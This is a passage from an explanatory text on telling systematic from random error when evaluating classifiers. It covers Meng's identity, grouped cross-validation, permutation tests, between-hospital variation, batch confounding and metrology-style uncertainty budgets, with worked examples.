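Volkov and colleagues also estimate that the new set has at least 436 more wrong labels among its 10,000 images than the old error rate would predict. They inferred this from images where two different models agree with each other but not with the label, so the estimate will be too high if both models make the same mistakes more often on unclear images. These explanations can't simply be added together, because fewer workers accept images with several objects or doubtful labels, and the adjustment for selection frequency therefore already includes part of the label effect.

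### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data*, Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for the error of a sample, whether or not it is random. Suppose the population of use has N cases, of which n are in the test set. For each case in the population, let Y be 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be 1 if the case is in the test set and 0 otherwise. Then

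sample accuracy − population accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f = n/N is the fraction of the population tested, and σ = √(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of Y for a population accuracy of p. ρ is the correlation between R and Y over the whole population. It is positive if cases that the classifier gets right are more likely to enter the test set.

The formula follows from the covariance of R and Y. The average of RY is f times the sample accuracy, so the covariance is f times the error on the left. The covariance also equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the formula.

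Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 among a million patients, and developers test 10,000 of them with ρ = 0.01. The error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.30 = 0.03, so they observe 0.93. Judged by the typical error, the effective sample size is approximately

f / [(1 − f)ρ²]

which is about 100 here. A correlation of 0.01 seems negligible, but it means that 1.03% of the patients whom the classifier gets right are in the test set, compared with 0.70% of those whom it gets wrong. In a random sample of any size from this population, ρ would typically be around 0.001. Meng's own example concerns election surveys. With ρ = 0.005, answers from 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, are worth a random sample of about 400.

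Testers can't calculate ρ from their results, because it depends on patients they did not test. They can still use the formula to work out how strong a selection effect would have to be to undermine a claim. The formula also shows why a larger sample may not help. If the developers test 40,000 patients recruited in the same way, both recruitment rates quadruple and ρ rises to about 0.02, but the error is still 0.03 and the effective sample size is still about 100.

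## How can a study tell systematic from random error?

To find a systematic error, a team has to change one part of the study, hold the rest fixed, and compare the scores before and after. Testing more cases or repeating the same analysis won't reveal the error, because every repetition contains it. The part that changed contributes random error if the scores only scatter around the same average, but if the average moves, at least one version of the study is systematically wrong for the claim in question.

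In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,600 hand movements by 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, and trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. Cross-validation with a random split of the movements gave an accuracy of 1.00 with both 10 and 40 folds. When they kept all of each child's movements on the same side of the split, the accuracy fell to 0.75.

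A shift like this also has to be larger than chance could produce. An accuracy of 0.75 means that ten of the 40 children were misclassified, whereas all 40 were classified correctly under the random split. If the two splits were equally good, the probability that all ten disagreements would favor the same split is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which matches the p-value that Cavallo and colleagues report.

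### Comparing splits

Teams can hold out larger and larger units, from single measurements to batches, sites and years, and see where the score changes. Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, did this with 332 near-infrared spectra of oat flour, two for each of 166 samples, from 12 cultivars and three harvests. Their model predicts a quantity instead of a class, so the table gives a typical prediction error, where lower is better.

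| Held out for testing | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One of the two spectra of every sample | 0.37 |
| Spectra chosen at random | 0.41 |
| Whole samples | 0.44 |
| Three whole cultivars | 0.58 |

The harvest year mattered most. Random cross-validation of a model built on the 2006 and 2007 harvests gave an error of 0.40, but the error on the 2008 harvest was 0.78. When Westad and Marini cross-validated by holding out one year at a time, the estimated error and the error on the 2008 harvest were both about 0.6.

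The error in 2008 fell because the split also affected the choice of model. Random cross-validation had selected a model with seven components, while holding out years selected a simpler one with five, which had a lower error on a new harvest. Cavallo and colleagues found the same effect when they tuned their classifier on random splits and tested it on children who were not in the training data. Its accuracy was 0.58, which is not significantly better than guessing.

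Comparing splits can only test the effect of a factor that varies within the data. If one instrument recorded every spectrum, no split can show how the classifier would perform on spectra from another instrument. Camacho points out that splitting a data set makes the test cases independent of everything the analysts do after the split, but not of anything that happened before it, including how the data were produced.

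A fall in the score also has more than one possible explanation. The model may have been recognising the children, or it may now lack examples it needs, as Little and colleagues objected. Cavallo and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to name the child who made each movement. It was right every time, so the movement data contained enough information to identify the children.

### Changing the training size

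Training on fewer cases shows whether performance is still improving as cases are added. If it is, cross-validation understates the finished model's performance. Testers should draw several training sets of each size, because a single small set may be unusually good or bad.

The same check can reveal a score that is too high. Cavallo and colleagues trained a classifier on 4, 10, 20 and 39 children. When they split the data by child, accuracy was no better than chance with 4 or 10 children, 0.61 with 20, and higher still with 39. When they split it randomly, accuracy was 1.00 at every size. Four children are too few for a classifier to learn what autistic movement has in common, so a perfect score at that size is a sign that the accuracy may be inflated.

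Errors that are the same at every training size, such as wrong reference labels or an unrepresentative set of patients, leave the shape of the curve roughly unchanged.

### Relabelling a random subset

A team can measure how much label errors bias a score by having experts relabel a random sample of the test cases without seeing the old labels or the classifier's answers. The team then calculates the classifier's accuracy on that sample with the old labels and with the new ones. The difference estimates the bias without assuming that mistakes are independent, as the label-error formula does.

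Suppose experts relabel 200 of 5,000 test cases in a two-class problem and change 12 labels. The classifier gains credit for nine of these cases and loses it for three, so its accuracy rises by 6/200, or 0.03. The standard error of this change is

√((12/200 − 0.03²)/200) = 0.017

and the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.06. The check has a random error of its own, and 200 cases are barely enough here. With 800 cases and the same proportions, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.05.

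Rechecking only the cases that the classifier appeared to get wrong takes less effort but can overstate its accuracy. In this example, it would find the nine gains and miss the three losses, so accuracy would seem to rise by 0.045. Even a random sample misses mistakes that the new experts share with the old ones, for instance because both follow the same faulty guideline.

### Null data

Another check is to run the complete analysis on data with no real relationship to find. Any performance above chance must then come from the analysis itself. Camacho generated 1,000 random variables for 20 samples, along with an unrelated quantity to predict. When he chose the best variables using all 20 samples and then ran nested cross-validation, the model appeared to predict fairly well. This apparent predictive power disappeared when he chose the variables inside the inner loop instead.

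The check takes little effort because the analyst only has to replace the data and rerun the same program. It tests every step, including those nobody suspected of causing errors, so it is most useful for analyses with many preprocessing stages.

One null run is not enough. With 20 cases in two equal classes, chance alone gives the accuracy a standard error of about 0.11, so a null score of 0.65 is little evidence of leakage. The average of 100 runs on fresh null data has a standard error of about 0.01, so an average of 0.65 would be clear evidence.

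Null data test only the analysis. Random numbers aren't grouped by patient, batch or hospital unless the analyst builds those groups in, so a program that puts spectra from one patient in both the training and test sets will still score at chance and pass.

### What to shuffle in a permutation test

A permutation test uses the real measurements and shuffles only their labels. The analyst repeats the analysis on many shuffled datasets, and the p-value is the share of them on which the classifier scores at least as well as it did on the original data. Each measurement is still linked to its batch and patient, but whether the test can detect a model that relies on batch or patient differences depends on how the analyst shuffles the labels.

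Take ten batches of 50 spectra, five batches for each class, and a classifier that can recognise batches perfectly but knows nothing about the classes. Its accuracy would be:

| Labels | Split by spectrum | Split by batch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | about 0.50 |
| Shuffled across single spectra | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Shuffled between whole batches | 1.00 | about 0.50 |

Shuffling the labels across individual spectra gives every batch a mixture of both labels, so the classifier can no longer predict the label by recognising the batch. The shuffled scores fall to 0.50, which makes the original score of 1.00 look highly significant. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the spectra, but they are related only through the batches.

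Shuffling labels between whole batches gives all 50 spectra in a batch the same new label. With a split by spectrum, the classifier can still learn each batch's label from the training spectra and apply it to the test spectra from that batch. It scores 1.00 on the shuffled labels, which shows that this split lets it score well just by recognizing batches.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test for data with many recordings per person and applied it to smartphone data from people with and without Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 participants, the shuffled labels gave an AUC of about 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC with the true labels fell in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned little or nothing beyond who was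 speaking. For screen-tapping data from the same number of people, the true labels gave a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease.

These results are also relevant to the dispute over splitting by person. Shuffled labels contain no disease pattern to learn, so a lack of training examples can't explain an AUC of 0.95. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs that models trained on few people missed part of the pattern, but concluded that this alone could not explain the gap between the two splits.

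A model can score no better with the true labels than with shuffled ones even when there is something to learn. In the study of autistic children, the random split gave an accuracy of 1.00, and the shuffled labels did about as well (p = 0.170). Yet the split by child showed a real difference between the groups, with an accuracy of 0.75 (p = 0.01). If a model can identify every child, its score is already at the maximum, so learning to recognize autism can't raise it.

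The number of batches also limits how low the test's p-value can go. There are 252 ways to assign five labels of each class to ten batches. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the accuracy, so at least two of these arrangements match the original score. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008. With six batches, the lowest possible value is 2/20, or 0.10, however many spectra each batch contains.

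The method needs a single label per person or batch, which rules out tasks like recognising whether someone is walking or sitting. For a known confounder such as sex, *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) proposes shuffling the disease labels separately among women and among men. Any link between sex and the disease survives the shuffling, so a classifier that still beats chance must be using that link. The paper also proposes estimating the size of the confounder's contribution from the scores on shuffled labels. A follow-up, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), shows that these estimates can be biased, so shuffling within groups is safer for detecting a confounder than for measuring its contribution.

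### Measuring the variation between sites

A team that tests one trained classifier at several hospitals can measure an effect that would be a hidden bias at any single one. The usual tool is a random-effects model, which treats the hospitals as a sample from a larger population of hospitals. For hospital i,

observed accuracy = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average accuracy over all such hospitals, uᵢ is how far this hospital's true accuracy lies from that average, and eᵢ is the error from testing a finite number of patients there. The variance of u is written τ². Testing more patients reduces e but not u.

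Here are five invented hospitals with 400 test patients each.

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The five scores have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.00225. The binomial formula gives a within-hospital variance of about 0.0004. Subtracting it leaves 0.00185 for τ², so the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between hospitals is 0.043.

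The standard error of the average is √(0.00225/5) = 0.021. With the t multiplier of 2.78 for five hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for μ is 0.74 to 0.86. Pooling all 2,000 patients and ignoring the hospitals would give 0.78 to 0.82.

A hospital that is thinking of buying the classifier wants to know its own accuracy, not the average. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true accuracy at one new, similar hospital. The standard approximation adds the variance between hospitals to the uncertainty of the average:

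average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²)

It uses k − 2 degrees of freedom for k hospitals. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that the t distribution partly accounts for τ² being an estimate. With a multiplier of 3.18, the interval runs from 0.65 to 0.95. The next table shows how the two intervals would change in a larger study if the estimate of τ² stayed the same.

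| Study | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals, 400 patients each | ±0.059 | ±0.153 |
| 5 hospitals, 4,000 patients each | ±0.054 | ±0.150 |
| 20 hospitals, 400 patients each | ±0.022 | ±0.093 |
| 100 hospitals, 400 patients each | ±0.009 | ±0.086 |

Including ten times as many patients per hospital barely changes the confidence interval or the prediction interval. Adding more hospitals can make the confidence interval as narrow as the team likes, but the prediction interval can't shrink below about ±0.084 because the classifier's true performance varies between hospitals.

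Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) give two examples in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*. QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Across 364 general practices in Britain, its average C statistic, which is equivalent to the AUC, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. The second example, a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, looked excellent on average over 12 studies, with 1.02 cases predicted for every case that occurred. The prediction interval for that ratio was 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict well under half the true number of cases or more than twice as many.

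A prediction interval reflects whatever varied between the studies it pools. In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, the pooled AUC from 34 reports was 0.913, with a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The reports covered different models, sepsis definitions and hospital settings, so the interval gives little information about how any one model's performance would vary between hospitals.

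### How little five sites reveal about the variance

The estimate of τ in the example is very uncertain. If the hospitals' accuracies follow a normal distribution, four times the observed variance divided by the true total variance follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which lies between 0.48 and 11.1 with 95% probability. This gives a 95% interval of 0.0008 to 0.0186 for the true total variance. Subtracting the within-hospital part and taking the square root gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.13 for τ. If τ were 0.02, nearly all hospitals would be within 0.04 of the average, but if it were 0.13, some would be more than 0.25 away.

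A study with five sites can also miss real variation entirely. If the true τ were 0.02, about the same as the standard error within each hospital, then in about 26% of such studies the five scores would vary no more than the binomial formula predicts. The estimate of τ² would then be zero, and the team might conclude that its classifier works equally well everywhere.

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 sets of studies for each of many conditions. With five studies of equal size and a between-study variance ten times the within-study variance, 95% prediction intervals contained the true value for a new study 94.9% of the time. When the two variances were equal, they did so 92.8% of the time, falling to 87.2% when one study was ten times as large as the others. The confidence interval based on the t distribution had better coverage, about 95% for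 equal-sized studies. Using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier reduced its coverage to 88% with five studies and a large variance between them.

A method can have good coverage on average and still produce bad individual intervals. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the true distribution each simulated interval contained. One bootstrap method achieved 95% coverage on average, even with few studies. But with five studies that differed substantially, 60% of its intervals contained more than 99% of the distribution, and a few contained only 20% to 60%. The 95% came from averaging many intervals that were too wide with a few that were far too narrow. A team with five hospitals has only one such interval and can't tell which kind it is. It would do better to report the five separate accuracies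 next to the interval, so that readers can see how few values it is based on.

The random-effects model also can't detect an error that all the sites share. If all five hospitals leave out patients with unclear symptoms, μ is too high for ordinary patients, though the scores may agree very well.

### When every class has its own batch

Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, simulated gene-expression data in two batches, with batch effects on many genes but no difference between the two classes. They varied how unevenly the classes were spread over the batches. With an even spread, nested cross-validation correctly gave an error of about 50%. The estimated error fell as the spread became more uneven, reaching zero when each class had its own batch. On new data without the batch effect, the error was about 50% in every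 case.

Statistical correction helps only when the confounding is mild. Soneson and colleagues used ComBat, a widely used program that adjusts the average and spread of each gene in each batch. When the classes really differed and the confounding was low, the correction produced better classifiers and almost unbiased performance estimates. With stronger confounding, the estimates remained too optimistic because ComBat was set to preserve differences between the classes, and part of the batch effect looked like a class difference.

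Partial confounding can undermine a study. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* describes classifiers meant to detect cancer from the RNA in blood platelets. The measurements depended on which hospital supplied the blood, and the researchers could not remove this effect without making the classifiers worse. They then collected new samples from 37 patients and 36 healthy controls at a single hospital, and classified them without knowing who was ill. The AUC was 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.69.

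With complete confounding, the data don't contain the answer. If one batch holds all the patients and the other all the healthy people, the average difference in any gene is

difference due to disease + difference due to batch

and the study measures only the sum. A larger sample measures the same sum more precisely. When Soneson and colleagues applied ComBat to such data, it made the two batches equal on average, which removes any effect of the disease along with the effect of the batch. It also pushed the cross-validated error well above 50%. Once the overall averages are equal, a gene that happens to be higher in patients in the training part must be lower in patients in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong direction.

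The checks described above also fail when each class has only one batch. Splitting by batch leaves only one class to train on. Shuffling labels between two whole batches can only swap the class names, so the p-value is always 1. If each class had several batches of its own, both methods could still reveal a model that relies on the peculiarities of single batches.

Researchers can create this problem just by combining data from their own patients with a public data set of healthy volunteers. Fixing it requires new measurements, for example from running some stored samples from each group together in a new batch. If the samples no longer exist, the study can show that a classifier separates the two sets of measurements, but not that it detects the disease.

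## How should random and systematic uncertainty be reported together?

The checks in the last section let a team estimate the size of some systematic errors and suspect others. Metrologists combine what they know and suspect about systematic errors with the random error in one statement. They look for every effect that could shift the result, correct for those whose size they can estimate, and include the uncertainty of each correction in the total. JCGM expresses every component as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty, so that they can all be combined in one calculation.

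The reported uncertainty should not include an allowance for mistakes. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) separates uncertainties, which are a normal part of measurement, from mistakes, which the analyst should find and fix. A team that discovers the same patients in its training and test data should split the data again rather than widen its interval. The same work advises against adding to the uncertainty the small differences found in checks the analysis has passed. Adding them would give larger uncertainties to teams that ran more checks.

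### Correcting before widening

Barlow's *Systematic Errors* gives the example of a steel rule calibrated at 15 °C and then used in a warmer laboratory. If the physicist knows both temperatures and how much steel expands, a correction removes the bias. If nobody recorded the laboratory temperature and the physicist knows it only to within a few degrees, the remaining doubt is a systematic uncertainty. Forgetting about expansion altogether is a mistake rather than a systematic uncertainty.

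JCGM advises against leaving a known bias in the result and quoting a wider interval, even though this may seem simpler. Suppose a classifier scores 0.88 on patients who were easier to classify than usual, and the team estimates that this raised the score by 0.04. All other uncertainty, including the doubt about the 0.04, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The table shows what happens to an interval of two standard uncertainties on either side of the result.

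| Treatment of the 0.04 | Interval | Chance of containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract it from the score | 0.80 to 0.88 | 95% |
| Leave it in, and count it as one more standard uncertainty | 0.79 to 0.97 | 99% |
| Leave it in, and combine it with the finished half-width of 0.04 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 80% |

Both ways of widening the interval put it in the wrong place. One produces an interval more than twice as wide as necessary, and the other produces an interval that misses the true value four times as often as it should. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, found the same pattern and proposed an asymmetric interval for people who can't correct the bias. Here that interval would be 0.88 with an uncertainty of 0 above and 0.08 below, which covers the same range as the corrected result.

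Phillips and colleagues were thinking of factories, where workers measure thousands of parts and correcting each reading would be slow and error-prone. That reason for leaving readings uncorrected hardly applies to a classifier's accuracy, which a team calculates once and can correct with one subtraction.

*Treatment of random and systematic effects* gives a better reason for leaving some biases uncorrected: a reasonable amount of work often fails to establish whether there is a bias at all. If relabelling a sample suggests a bias of 0.005 with a standard uncertainty of 0.02, subtracting 0.005 achieves almost nothing. The team can leave the score alone, but it still has to include the 0.02 in the reported uncertainty.

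### Turning judgement into a standard uncertainty

Some effects can't be measured within the study, so the team has to rely on earlier studies or expert opinion. Suppose pathologists say that 3% of the patients diagnosed with a disease don't have it, "give or take two percentage points". Under JCGM's rules, that range can correspond to quite different standard uncertainties, depending on what the pathologists mean by it.

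| Meaning of "give or take two points" | Calculation | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly within two points, all values equally likely | 2/√3 | 1.2 |
| Certainly within two points, middle values likelier | 2/√6 | 0.8 |
| 95% chance of being within two points | 2/1.96 | 1.0 |
| About two chances in three | 2 | 2.0 |
| Even chance | 2 × 1.48 | 3.0 |

It is therefore worth asking experts how sure they are of the limits they give. The second row is based on a triangular distribution and the last three rows on a normal distribution.

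Some statisticians object to giving a fixed offset a probability distribution, because repeating the measurement gives the same offset every time, so there is no long-run frequency. Barlow answers that there is sometimes a frequency in the population from which the source of the offset was drawn. A resistor in a circuit has one fixed value, but it came from a drawer of resistors whose values vary. Similarly, a test hospital is one of many that the team might have used. The pathologists' 3% was not drawn from any such population, so a distribution for it can only express how strongly they believe each value. JCGM accepts this meaning of probability for every component.

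JCGM also says that judgement can be at least as strong as statistical evidence. A standard deviation calculated from ten observations has a relative uncertainty of 24%, and one calculated from five has a relative uncertainty of 36%. An experienced pathologist may well know the error rate of a diagnosis with less uncertainty than either.

### An illustrative uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the components of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget, a table that gives each source, its size and how the sizes combine. In an invented example, a classifier detects a disease in 180 of 200 independent patients who have it, all at one hospital, so its observed sensitivity is 0.90. The team wants the average sensitivity over all similar hospitals. Earlier studies of the same classifier found that its true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05.

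The binomial formula gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.90 × 0.10/200) = 0.021 from the choice of patients. The test hospital's sensitivity could also differ from the average, which contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.05. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.021² + 0.05²) = 0.054.

The team then allows for the pathologists' 3%. Let e be the fraction of the 200 patients who don't have the disease, and f the fraction of those whom the classifier nevertheless labels diseased. If S is the true sensitivity at this hospital,

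observed sensitivity = (1 − e)S + ef

S = (observed sensitivity − ef)/(1 − e)

With e = 0.03, about six of the 200 patients are healthy. The team doesn't know f. Patients with a mistaken diagnosis probably look more ill than most healthy people, so the team assumes that f lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and uses 0.3. The corrected sensitivity is (0.90 − 0.009)/0.97 = 0.919.

If the pathologists are certain of their limits and consider all values within them equally likely, the standard uncertainty of e is 0.012, which contributes 0.007 to the uncertainty in S. The uncertainty in f contributes 0.004, and the two combine in quadrature to give 0.008.

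| Source | Evidence | Before label correction | After label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of patients | 180 of 200 correct | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Choice of hospital | Earlier studies | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Label correction | Pathologists' judgement | not included | 0.008 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Estimated sensitivity | | 0.900 | 0.919 |

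The correction moves the estimate by almost as much as the sampling error but barely changes the total uncertainty. The components are combined by adding their squares, so small ones contribute little. If one component is a third as large as another, the total is only about 5% larger than the larger component alone.

Over 80% of the total variance comes from the choice of hospital, so the team should spend its money on testing at more hospitals rather than testing more patients at the same one. Testing 800 patients at the same hospital would lower the combined uncertainty from 0.055 to 0.052. Keeping the total at 200 patients but testing 40 at each of five hospitals would lower it to 0.032.

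The uncertainty budget also depends on the target. Performance at a particular new hospital deviates from the average, and adding the variance between hospitals raises the total to 0.074.

JCGM warns against counting an effect twice. If the earlier studies calculated the 0.05 from uncorrected scores, differences in labelling may already account for part of it, and the team should then count only the rest.

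### Adding in quadrature or linearly

Taking the square root of the sum of squares is called adding in quadrature. It is a special case of the general formula for two components that affect the result directly,

u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r u₁u₂

where r is the correlation between the two errors. If r is 0, the last term disappears. If r is 1, the formula becomes u = u₁ + u₂, which is linear addition. Adding the three lines of the budget linearly would give 0.080 instead of 0.055.

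Adding uncertainties in quadrature treats the errors as independent, while adding them linearly treats them as rising and falling together. JCGM illustrates the linear case with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, all calibrated against a single standard whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. Any error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the ten in series is 1 ohm, not the 0.32 ohm that quadrature would give.

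The same thing happens when ten hospitals diagnose patients by the same faulty guideline. If the guideline contributes 0.008 to the uncertainty at each hospital, it also contributes 0.008 to the uncertainty of their average, but combining the ten contributions in quadrature would wrongly reduce it to 0.0025. The simplest remedy is to list the guideline once in the uncertainty budget for the average, and to include in each hospital's line only the uncertainty specific to that hospital. The lines are then independent and can be combined in quadrature.

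According to *Bayesian reasoning versus conventional statistics in High Energy Physics*, physicists usually add systematic errors in quadrature for a pragmatic reason: they already trust the formula for statistical errors. Treating probability as a degree of belief gives a stronger justification, because variances then add for any quantities that are independent given what the team knows.

Adding uncertainties linearly overstates the total when the errors are independent, because it treats them as if they would all be large in the same direction at once. Some people prefer linear addition because it is cautious.

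### Four ways to report the result

The table shows four ways to report the corrected sensitivity from the budget.

| Form of report | Result |
|---|---|
| One combined interval | 0.92, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Separate terms | 0.919 ± 0.022 (statistical) ± 0.051 (systematic) |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.80 to 1.00, without sampling error |
| Quantitative bias analysis | 0.906 to 0.936 from label errors alone; about 0.73 to 0.98 from all sources |

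The combined interval is the easiest to use. The one in the table is calculated on the logarithm of the odds, S/(1 − S), and converted back, because 0.919 ± 1.96 × 0.055 gives an upper limit of 1.03, and sensitivity can't exceed 1. The resulting interval extends much further down than up, as it should for a sensitivity near 1.

Particle physicists usually report random and systematic uncertainty as separate terms. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, which describes practice at the BaBar experiment, recommends quoting the systematic uncertainty separately and describing its sources. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* says that separating the two has little advantage for a single result, because 12.2 ± 0.3 ± 0.4 could just as well be written as 12.2 ± 0.5. The extra number mainly indicates that more data would not help much.

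Reporting random and systematic uncertainty separately matters when several results share an error. Suppose a second classifier has a sensitivity of 0.86 on another 200 patients at the same hospital, compared with 0.90 for the first. If the hospital shifts both scores equally, the shift cancels, and the standard uncertainty of the difference is 0.032. A reader who had only the combined uncertainty for each classifier would calculate 0.078. But a hospital may suit one classifier better than the other, so the correct uncertainty is probably between these two values.

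Some components of uncertainty, like a titrant's concentration, are systematic for one purpose and random for another, so a fixed split into random and systematic terms won't suit every reader. JCGM asks for a complete list of components in any detailed report, which lets readers combine them as their own question requires.

Worst-case bounds don't require an assumed probability distribution. Under the label assumptions, the sensitivity is between 0.904 and 0.942, and a team that rules out its hospital differing from the average by more than 0.10 gets the range in the table. Bounds are useful when even the worst one is good enough for the decision. Otherwise they are hard to use, because nobody knows how probable the values near the ends are, and JCGM points out that such limits can't be used in later uncertainty calculations.

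Quantitative bias analysis comes from epidemiology, where researchers often have to judge how far misdiagnosis or an unmeasured cause could have distorted a study. In its simplest form they recalculate the result for a few fixed values of the unknown quantities. In the probabilistic form they do the following:

1. Write down how the bias arises, as in the formula with e and f.
2. Give each unknown quantity a distribution, here 0.01 to 0.05 for e and 0.1 to 0.5 for f.
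3. Draw a value of each at random and calculate the corrected sensitivity.
4. Add a random draw for sampling error and for any other components.
5. Repeat thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results.

In this example the method gives almost the same answer as the budget because the label correction is small. It is more useful for large corrections and for skewed or correlated quantities, for which the formula for adding variances works poorly. It can also reveal assumptions that contradict the data. If the classifier had recognised 97% of the patients, e = 0.05 and f = 0.1 would imply a true sensitivity of 1.016, so at least one of the assumed values would be very unlikely.

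### Objections to uncertainty budgets

One fair criticism is that a guess like 0.05 looks more precise than it is once it appears in a table and is used in a formula. The guesses may also tend to be too large. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes experimenters who guess an uncertainty to avoid the work of evaluating it, inflate the guess in case someone proves them wrong, and call the result conservative. JCGM also rejects deliberate inflation, because an overstated uncertainty can make people buy instruments they don't need or throw away good products.

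A team that leaves the line out and reports 0.90 ± 0.021 for all similar hospitals in effect assumes no variation between hospitals, which is a worse guess than 0.05. The team can show how much the combined uncertainty depends on the 0.05 by trying other values. In the example, the combined uncertainty falls to 0.034 with 0.025 and rises to 0.103 with 0.10. If the conclusion changes within that range, the team needs better evidence about the variation between hospitals.

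Particle physicists have begun to include uncertainty about the size of systematic errors in their calculations. Canonero and Cowan (2024), in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*, use a model of this kind, in which the final uncertainty depends partly on how well the combined measurements agree. *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data* (2026) applies the model to collision data on the structure of the proton. The fitted uncertainties widened, but the estimates hardly changed. The method needs several measurements to compare, so a study with data from one hospital can only vary its assumptions by hand.

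An uncertainty budget also can't include effects that nobody has recognised, and adding a line for "unknown effects" would inflate the total in the way described above. A team can name the effects it considered but could not estimate. It can also have someone else measure the same thing by another method, which JCGM recommends as a way to uncover unrecognised effects.

Some biases can only go one way, so a symmetric ± does not suit them. Near-duplicate images in the training and test sets, for instance, usually raise a score. JCGM treats a similar case in titration, where a chemist always adds slightly too much reagent. If the excess could be anything from zero to C, the chemist subtracts C/2 and includes a standard uncertainty of C/√12. A team that can no longer remove the duplicates, and believes they raised its score by between 0 and 0.04, would subtract 0.02 and include a standard uncertainty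 of 0.012.

If the remaining uncertainty is still clearly lopsided, the team should draw from the distributions, as in quantitative bias analysis. Adding all the upward uncertainties in quadrature, and then all the downward ones, is a common shortcut, but Barlow shows in *Asymmetric Errors* that it is wrong. Suppose there are many independent errors, each reaching twice as far up as down. Some go up while others go down, so their sum becomes more symmetric as errors are added. The shortcut instead gives a total that is as lopsided as each individual error, however many there are.

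### Proposals from metrology institutes

Recent work at metrology institutes covers parts of this procedure. The 2025 framework by Bilson and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory traces the uncertainty of individual predictions to sources such as wrong training labels and the choice of model, but it does not provide an uncertainty budget for a classifier's overall accuracy. In an earlier chapter from the same laboratory, Adel and colleagues insist that a measurement without an uncertainty is incomplete, but their framework for machine learning concentrates on models that predict quantities. NIST's February 2026 publication on language models addresses overall accuracy, but its intervals cover only random error.

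Few studies report random and systematic uncertainty together. *Navigating the complexity* (Giussani, Gorla and colleagues, 2024), a review of statistical models of spectra, finds that researchers rarely discuss the uncertainty of their results at all. The surveys of published classifiers and medical imaging papers described earlier found that few gave even an ordinary confidence interval, which is the easiest part of an uncertainty budget to report.

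A team could report the example from the budget like this:

> "We estimate that the classifier's average sensitivity at hospitals similar to ours is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.98. The classifier gave correct results for 180 of 200 independent patients at one hospital, and we added 0.019 to the observed sensitivity to correct for mistaken diagnoses. We combined three standard uncertainties in quadrature: 0.022 for the choice of patients, 0.050 for the choice of hospital (from earlier studies) and 0.008 for the correction (from expert judgement). The interval does not allow for future changes in equipment or patients."

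## What does validation guidance require, and is it followed?

Beleites and colleagues refer readers to five works for guidance on validating a classifier with low total uncertainty. Four of them are mainly about getting a reliable estimate from one data set. In the fifth, Esbensen and Geladi argue that one data set is never enough and that researchers should give up cross-validation. Newer guidelines include advice from both sides, but reviews of published papers suggest that many researchers follow neither.

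### Five standard works

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), covers the general theory, including learning curves and the difference between the error of one trained model and the average error of a method. It also includes a well-known simulation of selecting variables before cross-validation, with 50 cases and 5,000 random variables. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used the 100 variables most correlated with the class had an average cross-validated error of 3%, although its true error was 50%.

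The book also popularised the one-standard-error rule, which accounts for random error when choosing a model. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes based partly on the book, shows an example in which models with 10 to 15 variables all have almost the same cross-validated error. Which of these has the lowest error is mostly due to chance, so the rule picks the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the best model has an error of 0.150 with a standard error of 0.020, and a model with fewer variables has an error of 0.165, the rule picks the latter.

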